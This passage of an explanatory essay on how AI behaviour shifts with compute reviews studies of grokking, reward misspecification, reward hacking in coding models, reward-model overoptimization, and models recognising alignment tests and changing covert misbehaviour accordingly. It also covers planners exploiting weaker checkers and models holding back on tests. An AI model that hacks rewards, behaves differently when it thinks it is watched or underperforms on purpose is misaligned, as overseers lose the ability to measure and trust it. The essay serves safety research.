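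A model's probability for the correct digit stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved copies. The copies were 1,000 training steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. After step 10,000, each interval adds at most 10% to the training compute already used, so these jumps can be located much more precisely than those between separate models.

The change coincided with new patterns in the model's attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. One head began to attend to the preceding token, and another began to copy from the earlier occurrence of the sequence. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first saved version of the model that solved the task and imposed them on the version saved just before it. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one did. They chose the 16 heads by their effect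 on the same prompt, but because they changed nothing else in the network, the attention patterns must account for most of the jump.

This change of strategy is not a change of bounded-optimal program, because the machine and the task stayed the same. Training took a long time to find a better program. The timing depended on the seed, and some smaller models never solved the task. All ten runs solved it at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, and larger models solved it earlier on average. A jump between two sizes can therefore occur because the larger model learns faster, even if the smaller one could have learned the same mechanism.

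### When a general rule becomes cheaper than memorising

In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and performs poorly on others, then after much more training suddenly performs well on both. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this as a competition between two mechanisms inside the network, a memorising circuit that stores the answers and a generalising circuit that calculates them.

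Their main task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. Training minimises

prediction error + α × ½ × (size of the parameters)²

where α sets the strength of weight decay, the penalty on large parameters. Once both circuits give the right answers on the training data, training can lower this total by relying more on whichever circuit produces confident answers with smaller parameters. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more efficient.

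Memorising takes larger parameters as the number of examples grows, while the generalising circuit already handles new examples. In an invented example, the generalising circuit needs 10 units of parameter size whatever the amount of data, and memorising needs 0.01 units per example, so the two are equal at 1,000 examples. With 950 examples, memorising needs less, at 9.5 units. With 1,045, a tenth more data, it needs 10.45, and the generalising circuit needs less. Performance on the training examples would be perfect in both cases, but on new examples it would go from very poor to perfect. The delay in grokking occurs because the generalising circuit takes longer to learn, even though it needs smaller parameters when there is enough data.

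Varma and colleagues tested this account by predicting effects that nobody had reported. They trained networks on the full set of examples until they had grokked, then continued training them on only some of the examples. With fewer than a critical number of examples, accuracy on the others fell sharply to near zero. This number was the same for every strength of weight decay, as predicted, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion. They also predicted that runs near the critical number might end with middling accuracy, and at least 6 of 200 such runs clearly did.

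The experiment closely resembles bounded optimality. Two programs do equally well on the training task but behave completely differently on new inputs, and a limited resource determines which one is selected. However, the developer sets the penalty on parameters, and the machine has room for both circuits. The experiment also changes the data, which is part of the task, so E changes while M stays fixed.

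Varma and colleagues also point out that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, and that the change is sharp only if no circuits lie between the memorising and generalising ones. A model trained on ordinary text needs many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that differ widely in efficiency and learning speed. Many small switches between circuits at different times could add up to a smooth curve.

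### Why a model might go back to memorising

Loss and complexity can also favour memorising. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from its input without changing its parameters. In one task, the model is given a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and must predict the next colour. Training uses a fixed collection of urns, each with its own mix of colours.

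A model can memorise the training urns and work out which one it is seeing, or it can estimate the mix from the balls drawn so far. Memorising gives better predictions for the training urns, but estimating also works for new ones. With an intermediate number of urns, the models first learned to estimate and later switched to memorising.

Wurgaft and colleagues predict the balance between the two strategies from

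log odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK^β

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the loss is for memorising than for estimation, and ΔK^β is how much more complex memorising is. The researchers fitted α, β and γ to each type of task. At first the complexity term dominates, so the model mostly estimates. The advantage in loss then accumulates until it outweighs the extra complexity. More urns make memorising more complex, which delays the switch to it.

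This formula can give a gradual or an abrupt change. Suppose α = 0.5 and the two terms are equal after 10,000 steps. If each term is 10 at that point, increasing training by a tenth, from 9,500 to 10,450 steps, raises the weight on memorising from 44% to 56%. If each is 100, the same increase raises the weight from 7% to 90%. The model changes more suddenly when the strategies differ more in complexity.

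In three kinds of task, the predicted weights correlated with the networks' measured behaviour at 0.98 or 0.99. The formula also predicted behaviour in conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used to fit it. They found that networks with wider layers memorised more, as if the penalty on complexity were smaller. In the urn task, a larger model can therefore do worse on new urns because it fits the training urns more closely.

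The approach comes from *rational analysis*, a method in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a task under computational limits, so it is related to bounded optimality. The formula also resembles the one for the inspector who pays for information, because both weigh performance against a penalty and allow mixtures of strategies. Here the penalty is the compressed size of a strategy's code and data, which only roughly approximates what a Transformer needs to carry it out. The analysis also covers only tasks where two strategies explain nearly all the behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

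### Training does not find the best program

In both the grokking and the urn experiments, a network's strategy depends on how long it has been trained. A network that memorises early because memorising is quick to learn is using an inferior program, not the best one for a smaller machine.

The path of training can also affect which strategies a network uses. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes networks that learn to use information in their input and later replace this with a strategy that also relies on stored answers. The two strategies partly help each other develop, so one may appear for a while even though it would never perform better in a direct comparison. Its appearance is therefore weak evidence that it was the best choice at that budget.

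A better test is whether the smaller model could run the larger one's strategy. As Zhao and colleagues note, Charlie Snell and others found in 2024 that some abilities appear at smaller scales if developers train the model specifically on the task. In those cases, the smaller model could have run the strategy all along, but that may not have been the best use of its capacity, because a general-purpose model has many other things to learn.

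Suppose common words take 6 units of capacity and improve text prediction by 60 points, grammar takes 4 units and adds 30, and arithmetic takes 5 units and adds 10. With 14 units, the best model learns words and grammar and scores 90. With 15 units, it can also learn arithmetic and scores 100. A 7% increase in capacity raises the overall score by about a ninth but takes arithmetic from nothing to mastery. This would be a switch to a different bounded-optimal program, and training the 14-unit model on arithmetic alone would not disprove it. A more useful experiment would measure what else the smaller model loses when it learns arithmetic. Real abilities are easier to learn in part than these blocks of capacity, which would make the jump less abrupt.

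### One model, two scores

Successive commercial models usually differ in more than compute, and the conditions they are tested under may differ too. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Its creator, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with another.

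With the Standard harness, the only things the model keeps from one request to the next are the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
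|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At the high setting, changing the harness alone added 45 points. The trained model was the same in every test, so this jump involved no new training or larger network. In bounded-optimality terms, the harness is part of the machine, and the Provider Adapter gives the same program a better memory. Runs with the adapter also saved computation, using 49% fewer tokens on the games that both set-ups solved.

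OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from retaining its reasoning and condensing its conversations. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for working 3D scenes. Astra's score on the benchmark's 13-step tasks was about a fifth of its score on short tasks, but the decline was much smaller when Astra worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool.

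Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's own earlier comparison to 62.7% against 7.8%. The gain between these successive models is still about 55 points. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in capability, but says it does not claim that the model is a general intelligence equal to people.

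We can't assume that compute alone explains those 55 points. OpenAI credits Astra to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, any of which could have changed how the model plays. ARC Prize describes something like a strategy, in which Astra turned each game into a compact symbolic model with its own shorthand for positions, rules and plans. But ARC Prize had seen similar note-taking in other models, and found Astra's notes remarkable for their precision and density, so Astra may have been using an old strategy more skilfully. Even a modest improvement in working out the rules could produce a large rise in the score, because frontier models generally complete a game about as efficiently as people do once they grasp how it works.

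## What happened to safety-relevant behaviour when compute was varied?

The early experiment closest to this question is in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote a true reward for each environment and nine deliberately flawed proxies in all. They trained each agent on a proxy, then measured both rewards. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

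| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell in larger networks | Sharp change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
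| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts medical risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it dropped sharply at some network size, and the agent's behaviour changed at the same point.

In the clearest case, cars join a highway from a slip road. The agent controls a few cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designer wants short journeys, but the agent is rewarded for average speed, as a proxy. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars and never merged, so the highway flowed faster but the people in the stopped cars didn't reach their destinations.

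An invented example shows how stopping on the slip road can raise the proxy, average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars, two of them on the slip road, and all travel at 20 metres a second if the two merge. If the two stop and the other 18 speed up to 24, the average is 21.6. In this example, stopping raises the proxy whenever the highway cars speed up by more than a ninth.

This may not be a switch point, although it looks like one. The best achievable proxy reward should not jump at a switch point, yet Pan and colleagues saw the proxy reward rise rapidly at the threshold. A network that always brakes is also about as simple as a network can be, so a small one could probably have done the same. If so, the smaller networks had room for this program too, and training found it more easily in the larger ones.

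It is also unclear how abrupt the change was. The same paper includes a benchmark with 23 of the policies from this traffic case. Even if their sizes were evenly spread over only a 100-fold range, each network would be about 23% larger than the one before, too wide a gap for the 10% test used earlier. Ruling out luck would require repeated training runs at each size.

Whether larger networks did worse in the COVID-19 case depends on whose goals count. They imposed restrictions earlier, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. True reward fell because it also counted the political damage from restricting people before many were visibly ill. A designer who cared only about health and the economy would have called this an improvement. Similarly, in the insulin case, larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan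 and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, yet the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall.

When the proxy penalised shooting in Riverraid, agents with larger networks shot less but flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the true reward rose. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. With the proxy that undervalued smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training did. Both rewards rose at first, then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. Whether a proxy causes harm can therefore depend on which budget is increased.

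Pan and colleagues also gave the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration. The proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell, much as programs with equal scores can behave differently.

### Reward hacking in language models

Later experiments used language models that write code. An agent *hacks* its reward when it earns a high proxy reward by exploiting a flaw while failing the intended task. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming-contest problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete suite with three known loopholes. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on that suite and less than 10% on the complete suite.

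With the same training budget, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up hacking in 8% of attempts, one with 7 billion in 48%, and one with 14 billion in 65%. Beigi and colleagues call this pattern "threshold-like", but three sizes cannot establish a threshold. Hacking rose by an average of about 2.5 percentage points for each 10% increase in size between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and by about 2.3 points between 7 and 14 billion, so a steady rise with the logarithm of size fits the figures just as well. The 14-billion model was instruction-tuned, but the 7-billion model appears not to have been, so size may not explain all of the difference between them.

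Behaviour also changed with the amount of training. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the proxy rose to 86%. Sustained hacking, defined as a hacking rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164, so a check at step 100 would have missed it.

Low hacking rates were also a poor predictor of later hacking. Beigi and colleagues asked each saved version of the model about fixed solutions, to test whether it could explain how a wrong program might pass. When versions hacked in under 5% of attempts but answered these questions well, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 37%. In another experiment, they trained a model that hacked in 40% of attempts on the complete tests for 80 steps, which lowered the rate to 3%. After they restored the flawed tests, the rate reached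 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time, so the corrected reward had suppressed the behaviour without removing what the model had learned.

The relative reward for hacking and legitimate solutions seems to determine when hacking takes over. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), policies that had been solving tasks legitimately went back to hacking when legitimate reward was scarce. Easier tasks prevented this in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, but not in a small Llama model that solved fewer of them. In both models, hacking returned sooner when there was a limit on how many correct solutions could count in each training step. Similarly, the code-guessing agent in the earlier section stayed honest as long as honest work earned more reward.

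*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model and graders with exploitable biases. Hacking began at very different times and grew at different speeds across settings, and in two settings it never appeared. The researchers suspect that it would have appeared in those two only after much more training. If so, its absence is little evidence that a longer run would be free of hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits a set of small grid worlds built for safety tests, found that optimising the visible reward reliably raised it but did not improve, and could lower, a hidden safety score.

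*SpecBench* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction. It gives coding agents visible tests, then runs hidden ones, and measures reward hacking as the difference between the two scores. Models with higher MMLU exam scores had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, and the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests because they built programs that worked. *SpecBench* compares finished models, which differ in much more than compute, whereas Beigi and colleagues trained theirs on the flawed tests. More capable models are better both at doing the task properly and at finding loopholes, so the net effect of capability depends on which of the two the reward favours.

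### Smooth decline under a learned reward

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a developer optimises such a score too hard. Because human judgements are expensive, the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true ones. It then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the larger model's choices.

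The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n* sampling: generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. Inference compute grows with n. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the model's answers from their original distribution by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of this divergence, the true score followed

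R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The true score rises, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives these results.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 0.38 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with ln d in place of the second d.

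For best-of-n, some of this smoothness is mathematically guaranteed. If the proxy ranks every possible answer and u is the share of answers below some rank, the chance that the best of n answers falls below that rank is u^n. With 10% more answers, the chance is u^(1.1n), which never differs from u^n by more than 0.035. Extra sampling only moves probability from lower ranks to higher ones, so the frequency of any behaviour, safe or unsafe, changes by at most 3.5 percentage points. Doubling n changes it by at most 25 points. A small increase in n therefore cannot cause a sudden jump in behaviour as long as the model and the proxy stay fixed, though many doublings can still make a rare behaviour almost certain. This limit does not apply to reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself.

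The size of the policy, the model that writes the answers, made little difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true score at almost the same divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and true score. This contrasts with Pan and colleagues' results, but this evidence covers only two policy sizes. Reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

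Successors have extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean rule. In their model, the average gain over the original policy cannot exceed

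σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt.

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once that is the data term, more optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Doubling the data raises the useful divergence by only about 0.69 units. The gain grows roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter judge, up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. The set-up resembles that of Marklund and colleagues' theorem on fixed proxies, but Aouad and colleagues' result caps the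 gain and does not predict a catastrophe.

The results of these studies probably look smoother than those of the traffic experiment because they average a chat model's score over many prompts, whereas one decision, whether to merge, settled most of the traffic agent's reward. If the best answer to each prompt changes at a different level of compute, those changes are hardly visible in the average. A forbidden action that occurs once in a thousand answers would also be hardly visible.

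### Does longer reasoning make models safer?

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the inference compute of 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters by limiting them to between 100 and 16,000 tokens. Judged by final answers, longer reasoning helped or did no harm. With more tokens, QwQ-32B correctly ignored unauthorised instructions in about 75% of cases, up from about 35%, and kept a secret in about 80%, up from about 60%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, staying at around 70% in Qwen3-8B, for example. Wu and colleagues note that Zaremba and others had earlier found much the same in OpenAI's o1 models.

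The result reversed when the reasoning was judged instead of the final answer. In R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases without unauthorised content in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% on the first test. This direction makes sense because extending a chain of reasoning cannot remove forbidden content it already contains. Even if each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of being the first violation, the chance of at least one rises from 1% in 100 tokens to 80% in 16,000.

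Given more time, the same program can satisfy one safety property more often and another less often. For example, reflection can help it keep a secret out of its final answer, but keeping the secret out of all its reasoning can only get harder as the reasoning gets longer. Leaks in the reasoning matter less if it is hidden from users, but they still matter if the model can use tools while it reasons, because an action may take effect before the final answer.

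Longer reasoning can also make answers less reliable. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial counting questions padded with irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned briefly, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% with longer reasoning. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions with five distractions fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high at every reasoning length. In safety questionnaires, Claude Sonnet 4 produced more statements of self-preservation in its longer reasoning, but these statements are not evidence of what it would do.

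These experiments tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways, which can give different results. In one, the researchers asked the model to reason for longer. In the other, they sampled several answers to the same question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. On logic puzzles, o3-mini became more accurate when asked to reason for longer, but when it chose the length itself, its longer answers were less accurate than its shorter ones. Only the first method shows what a larger budget does, because in the second, a long answer may be a sign that the model was already struggling with the question.

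The same distinction matters in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether models' errors are consistent. Suppose two models each get 10% of answers wrong over 100 questions asked many times. One always fails the same ten questions, while the other fails each question one time in ten. If we split squared error into bias and variance in the usual way, variance makes up none of the first model's error and 90% of the second's. A tester would find the first model's failures by asking each question once, but would need many repetitions to find the second's.

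Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were similarly accurate. But giving the models a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise concludes that longer reasoning does not in itself improve answers. Extra computation helps when it produces different attempts and there is a reliable way to choose among them. Otherwise, it may amplify mistakes.

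### Robustness and errors across model sizes

Hägele and colleagues also compared models of different sizes in the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the larger models' remaining errors were more consistent, while on the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They base this mostly on tasks with a known right answer, and a lower share of consistent errors does not mean fewer harmful errors.

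Safety improved with scale in an older set of experiments. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models on tasks such as detecting spam, using inputs altered to cause mistakes. Without training on such inputs, larger models were only slightly more robust, and the random seed or the choice of saved version could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. With that training, the trend was much clearer. On film reviews, attacks stronger than those used in training still succeeded about half the time against the smaller models, but less than 20% of the time against the larger ones.

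Only the larger models clearly benefited from the training when tested on a different kind of attack. Howe and colleagues describe a phase transition at about 100 million parameters. Someone who tested only models below that size would have concluded that this defence does not carry over to new attacks, which is wrong for larger models. However, every model received the same number of training rounds, and each round takes more compute for a larger model. With equal compute, the smaller models might have closed part of the gap.

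There is less evidence on how outright deception varies with model size. Gema and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models showed more social bias and repeated common falsehoods more often, but a model can repeat a falsehood without any strategy to mislead.

### Models that recognise a test

More training can also change how a model responds to being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported an example in September 2025. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) traced it in more detail in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. During part of the reinforcement learning used to train OpenAI's o3, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This training was meant to improve abilities, contained no alignment tests, and came before any safety training.

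Such remarks stayed at zero on tests of ability. Reasoning about graders and oversight in general increased on both kinds of test, even in a case where total reasoning stayed about the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, Apollo, 2025) describes evidence that such remarks affect behaviour. Covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed the remarks from the model's reasoning and decreased when they inserted them.

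This makes later checkpoints harder to compare with earlier ones. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of cases when it does not recognise a test and in 5% when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate is 29.5%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is about 25%, although its behaviour outside tests has not changed. If it also recognises some tests without mentioning it, and the true share it recognises is 60%, the measured rate is 15%. Discarding the cases where the model mentions being tested corrects the figure only if it was unaware in all the others.

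In many of the alignment tests, the measured rate of misaligned actions rose during o3's run or stayed about as high as before. In one test, which checked whether the model would misreport its earlier survey answers to a safety board, the rate fluctuated with no significant net change. The figures cannot show whether a steady rate means that the underlying behaviour stayed the same, or that it got worse but was masked by better behaviour in tests the model recognised as tests.

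Safety training had mixed results. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the end of this run to 0.7% in the released o3, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In another test, which gave the model a reason to underperform deliberately, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Hobbhahn adds that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also recognised tests more often as it was trained, so the problem is not confined to one company.

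### How sharp were the changes?

None of these studies shows a 50-point change in behaviour from a 10% increase in compute, and most compared budgets too far apart to detect one.

| Study | What varied | By how much | What changed | Sharp or gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Network size | 100- to 10,000-fold | True reward fell for five of nine proxies | Sharp for four, between widely spaced sizes |
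| Beigi and colleagues | Model size | 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | Hacking rose from 8% to 65% | Described as a threshold, but also fits a steady rise |
| Gao and colleagues | Answers sampled | 1 to 60,000 | True score rose, then fell | Gradual |
| Aouad and colleagues | Preference data | Up to 300,000 comparisons | Attainable gain rose slowly | Gradual |
| Wu and colleagues | Reasoning tokens | 100 to 16,000 | Final answers as robust or more so, visible reasoning less so | A trend over the whole range, with no reported jump |
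| Gema and colleagues | Reasoning length | From none to thousands of tokens | Accuracy fell on some tasks | Mostly gradual |
| Hägele and colleagues | Model size | Up to 32 billion parameters | Errors more consistent on easy questions, less on hard ones | Gradual and noisy |
| Howe and colleagues | Model size | 7 million to 1 billion parameters | Defences carried over to new attacks | Apparent threshold near 100 million |
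| Schoen and Nitishinskaya | Reinforcement learning | Early to late in one run | Stated awareness of tests rose from 2% to 20.6% | Unclear from the two figures |

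## How can designers and testers cover budgets they have not run?

Although developers cannot test an agent on hardware that does not exist yet, they can choose a design whose safety does not depend on the budget, or take measurements now that help predict the budgets at which the best strategy will change.

### Designs that survive a change of scale

*Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) describes three ways a plan for safe AI can depend on how capable the system is. A plan is robust to scaling up if it does not need the system to be weak, and robust to scaling down if it does not need the system to be strong. It is robust to relative scale if it does not need the system's parts to be about equally powerful.

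Garrabrant suggests checking for robustness to scaling up by imagining that the system really did maximise whatever it is optimising. The code-guessing agent from an earlier section fails this check, because with unlimited guesses it earns more by guessing than by honest work. A designer can work this out without running the agent at any budget. Similarly, a designer who asked how to maximise average traffic speed might have thought of keeping cars off the highway, as the larger networks in Pan and colleagues' experiment did.

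The check also rejects some designs that are safe in practice. A 128-bit code fails it, although no foreseeable machine could make enough guesses for guessing to be worthwhile. Garrabrant accepted that developers may knowingly build a system that is not robust to scale, as long as they take care not to scale it too far. That is reasonable for the 128-bit code because the designer knows the limit, but nobody can calculate the limit for most AI systems. Garrabrant worried about such plans because he expected large gains in capability to come quickly.

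Garrabrant's example for scaling down is a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts only on that basis. It is safe if the predictions are perfect, but errors can multiply when one prediction depends on another. If each prediction is right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 is right throughout only 37% of the time. Garrabrant expects a weakened system only to fail gracefully, not to keep working. For example, a filter that checks each action before it takes effect may run out of time on a slow or busy machine. The smaller budget is then more dangerous if unchecked actions go ahead, but the agent just gets less done if the filter blocks them.

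The AI safety company Conjecture at first saw little use in this requirement, since nobody had a plan that worked even for a perfect system. Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) explains that the company came to value the idea as a test of claims that solving one problem would be enough. One such claim is that if researchers could read everything a model thinks, they could catch every problem before it appeared. The argument fails if their tools are very good but incomplete, because the missing part may contain the problem. Researchers can still develop such tools, but this gap is a reason not to rely on them alone.

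When one part of a system proposes plans and another checks them for flaws, a planner that becomes much stronger than the checker may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Suppose every plan is harmful, the checker misses one in 1,000, and the system carries out any plan that passes. The table shows the chance that at least one harmful plan gets through as the planner's budget grows.

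| Plans proposed | Checker stays the same | Misses fall with the square root of the planner's budget | Misses fall in proportion to the planner's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 27% | 1% |

Training opposing parts of a system in the same way does not guarantee that they will be equally strong in use. An owner who has the system generate ten times as many plans without improving the checks changes the balance after training. This weakens an objection from a reader of Garrabrant's post, who doubted that relative scale was as fundamental as the other two kinds of robustness because developers often train opposing parts in the same way and have no reason to expect very different abilities.

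### Safety methods that improve with compute

*The Sweet Lesson*, an online essay, proposes that safety methods should become more reliable as compute grows. The title alludes to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods that can use more compute eventually beat methods built on human expertise. One example in the essay is debate, in which AI assistants argue against each other. A longer debate should give people more confidence in the result. Another is a guardrail proposed by Yoshua Bengio, which estimates the risk of a catastrophe and should get closer to the right answer the longer it computes.

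A method of this kind helps only if the result it approaches is safe. Under the essay's proposal, theorists would work out what each method would do with unlimited resources. Experimenters would then check whether the theory's assumptions hold in practice, for example whether training has converged.

One reply pointed out that training on human feedback already improves with compute, because larger reward models give scores that stay closer to the true reward, as Gao and colleagues found. But too much optimisation against a fixed reward model does harm, so the effect of extra compute depends on where the developer uses it. Another reply asked whether "scalable" alignment already meant alignment that improves with compute. The answer was that scalable oversight means supervising systems more capable than people. Its methods often improve with compute, but researchers usually don't state that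 aim.

The safety method has to improve at least as fast as the system it guards. In the third column of the table, the risk rises from 1% to 27% even though the checker keeps improving.

Developers can make the amount of checking grow in proportion to a model's activity, as OpenAI does with its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect every token a monitored model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the inference compute it monitors. However, the checks may not catch the same share of violations by a more capable model.

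### Measuring the forbidden strategy

In the code-guessing example, a tester can count how often the agent breaks the rule or measure how much the agent would gain by guessing, but only the second measurement gives warning of violations at budgets the tester has not run.

| Guesses per episode | Episodes with a violation | Value of guessing | Value of honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
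| 200,000 | 0% | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 400,000 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 800,000 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

To measure the value of guessing, the tester puts a copy of the agent in a sealed environment and makes it guess. The value doubles when the budget doubles, so after two or three tests the tester can predict that guessing will overtake honest work at about 629,000 guesses. Even one test is useful if the tester knows that the value is proportional to the budget. For example, a thousand episodes of 100,000 guesses each would produce about 95 successes, from which the tester could estimate that guessing overtakes honest work between about 530,000 and 780,000 guesses.

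The copy has to pursue the forbidden strategy as well as the real agent could. Suppose the copy guesses at random and forgets which codes it has tried. At 800,000 guesses it finds the code only 53% of the time, so honest work still looks better. The tester would expect the agent to switch strategies at about 961,000 guesses, but an agent that remembers its guesses would already have switched. On the page that records changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness in tests from the policy's first year. Some of them lacked basic techniques such as keeping the best of several answers or asking the model to reason in writing, though Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had seriously underestimated what the model could do. A model that recognises a test may also hold back deliberately.

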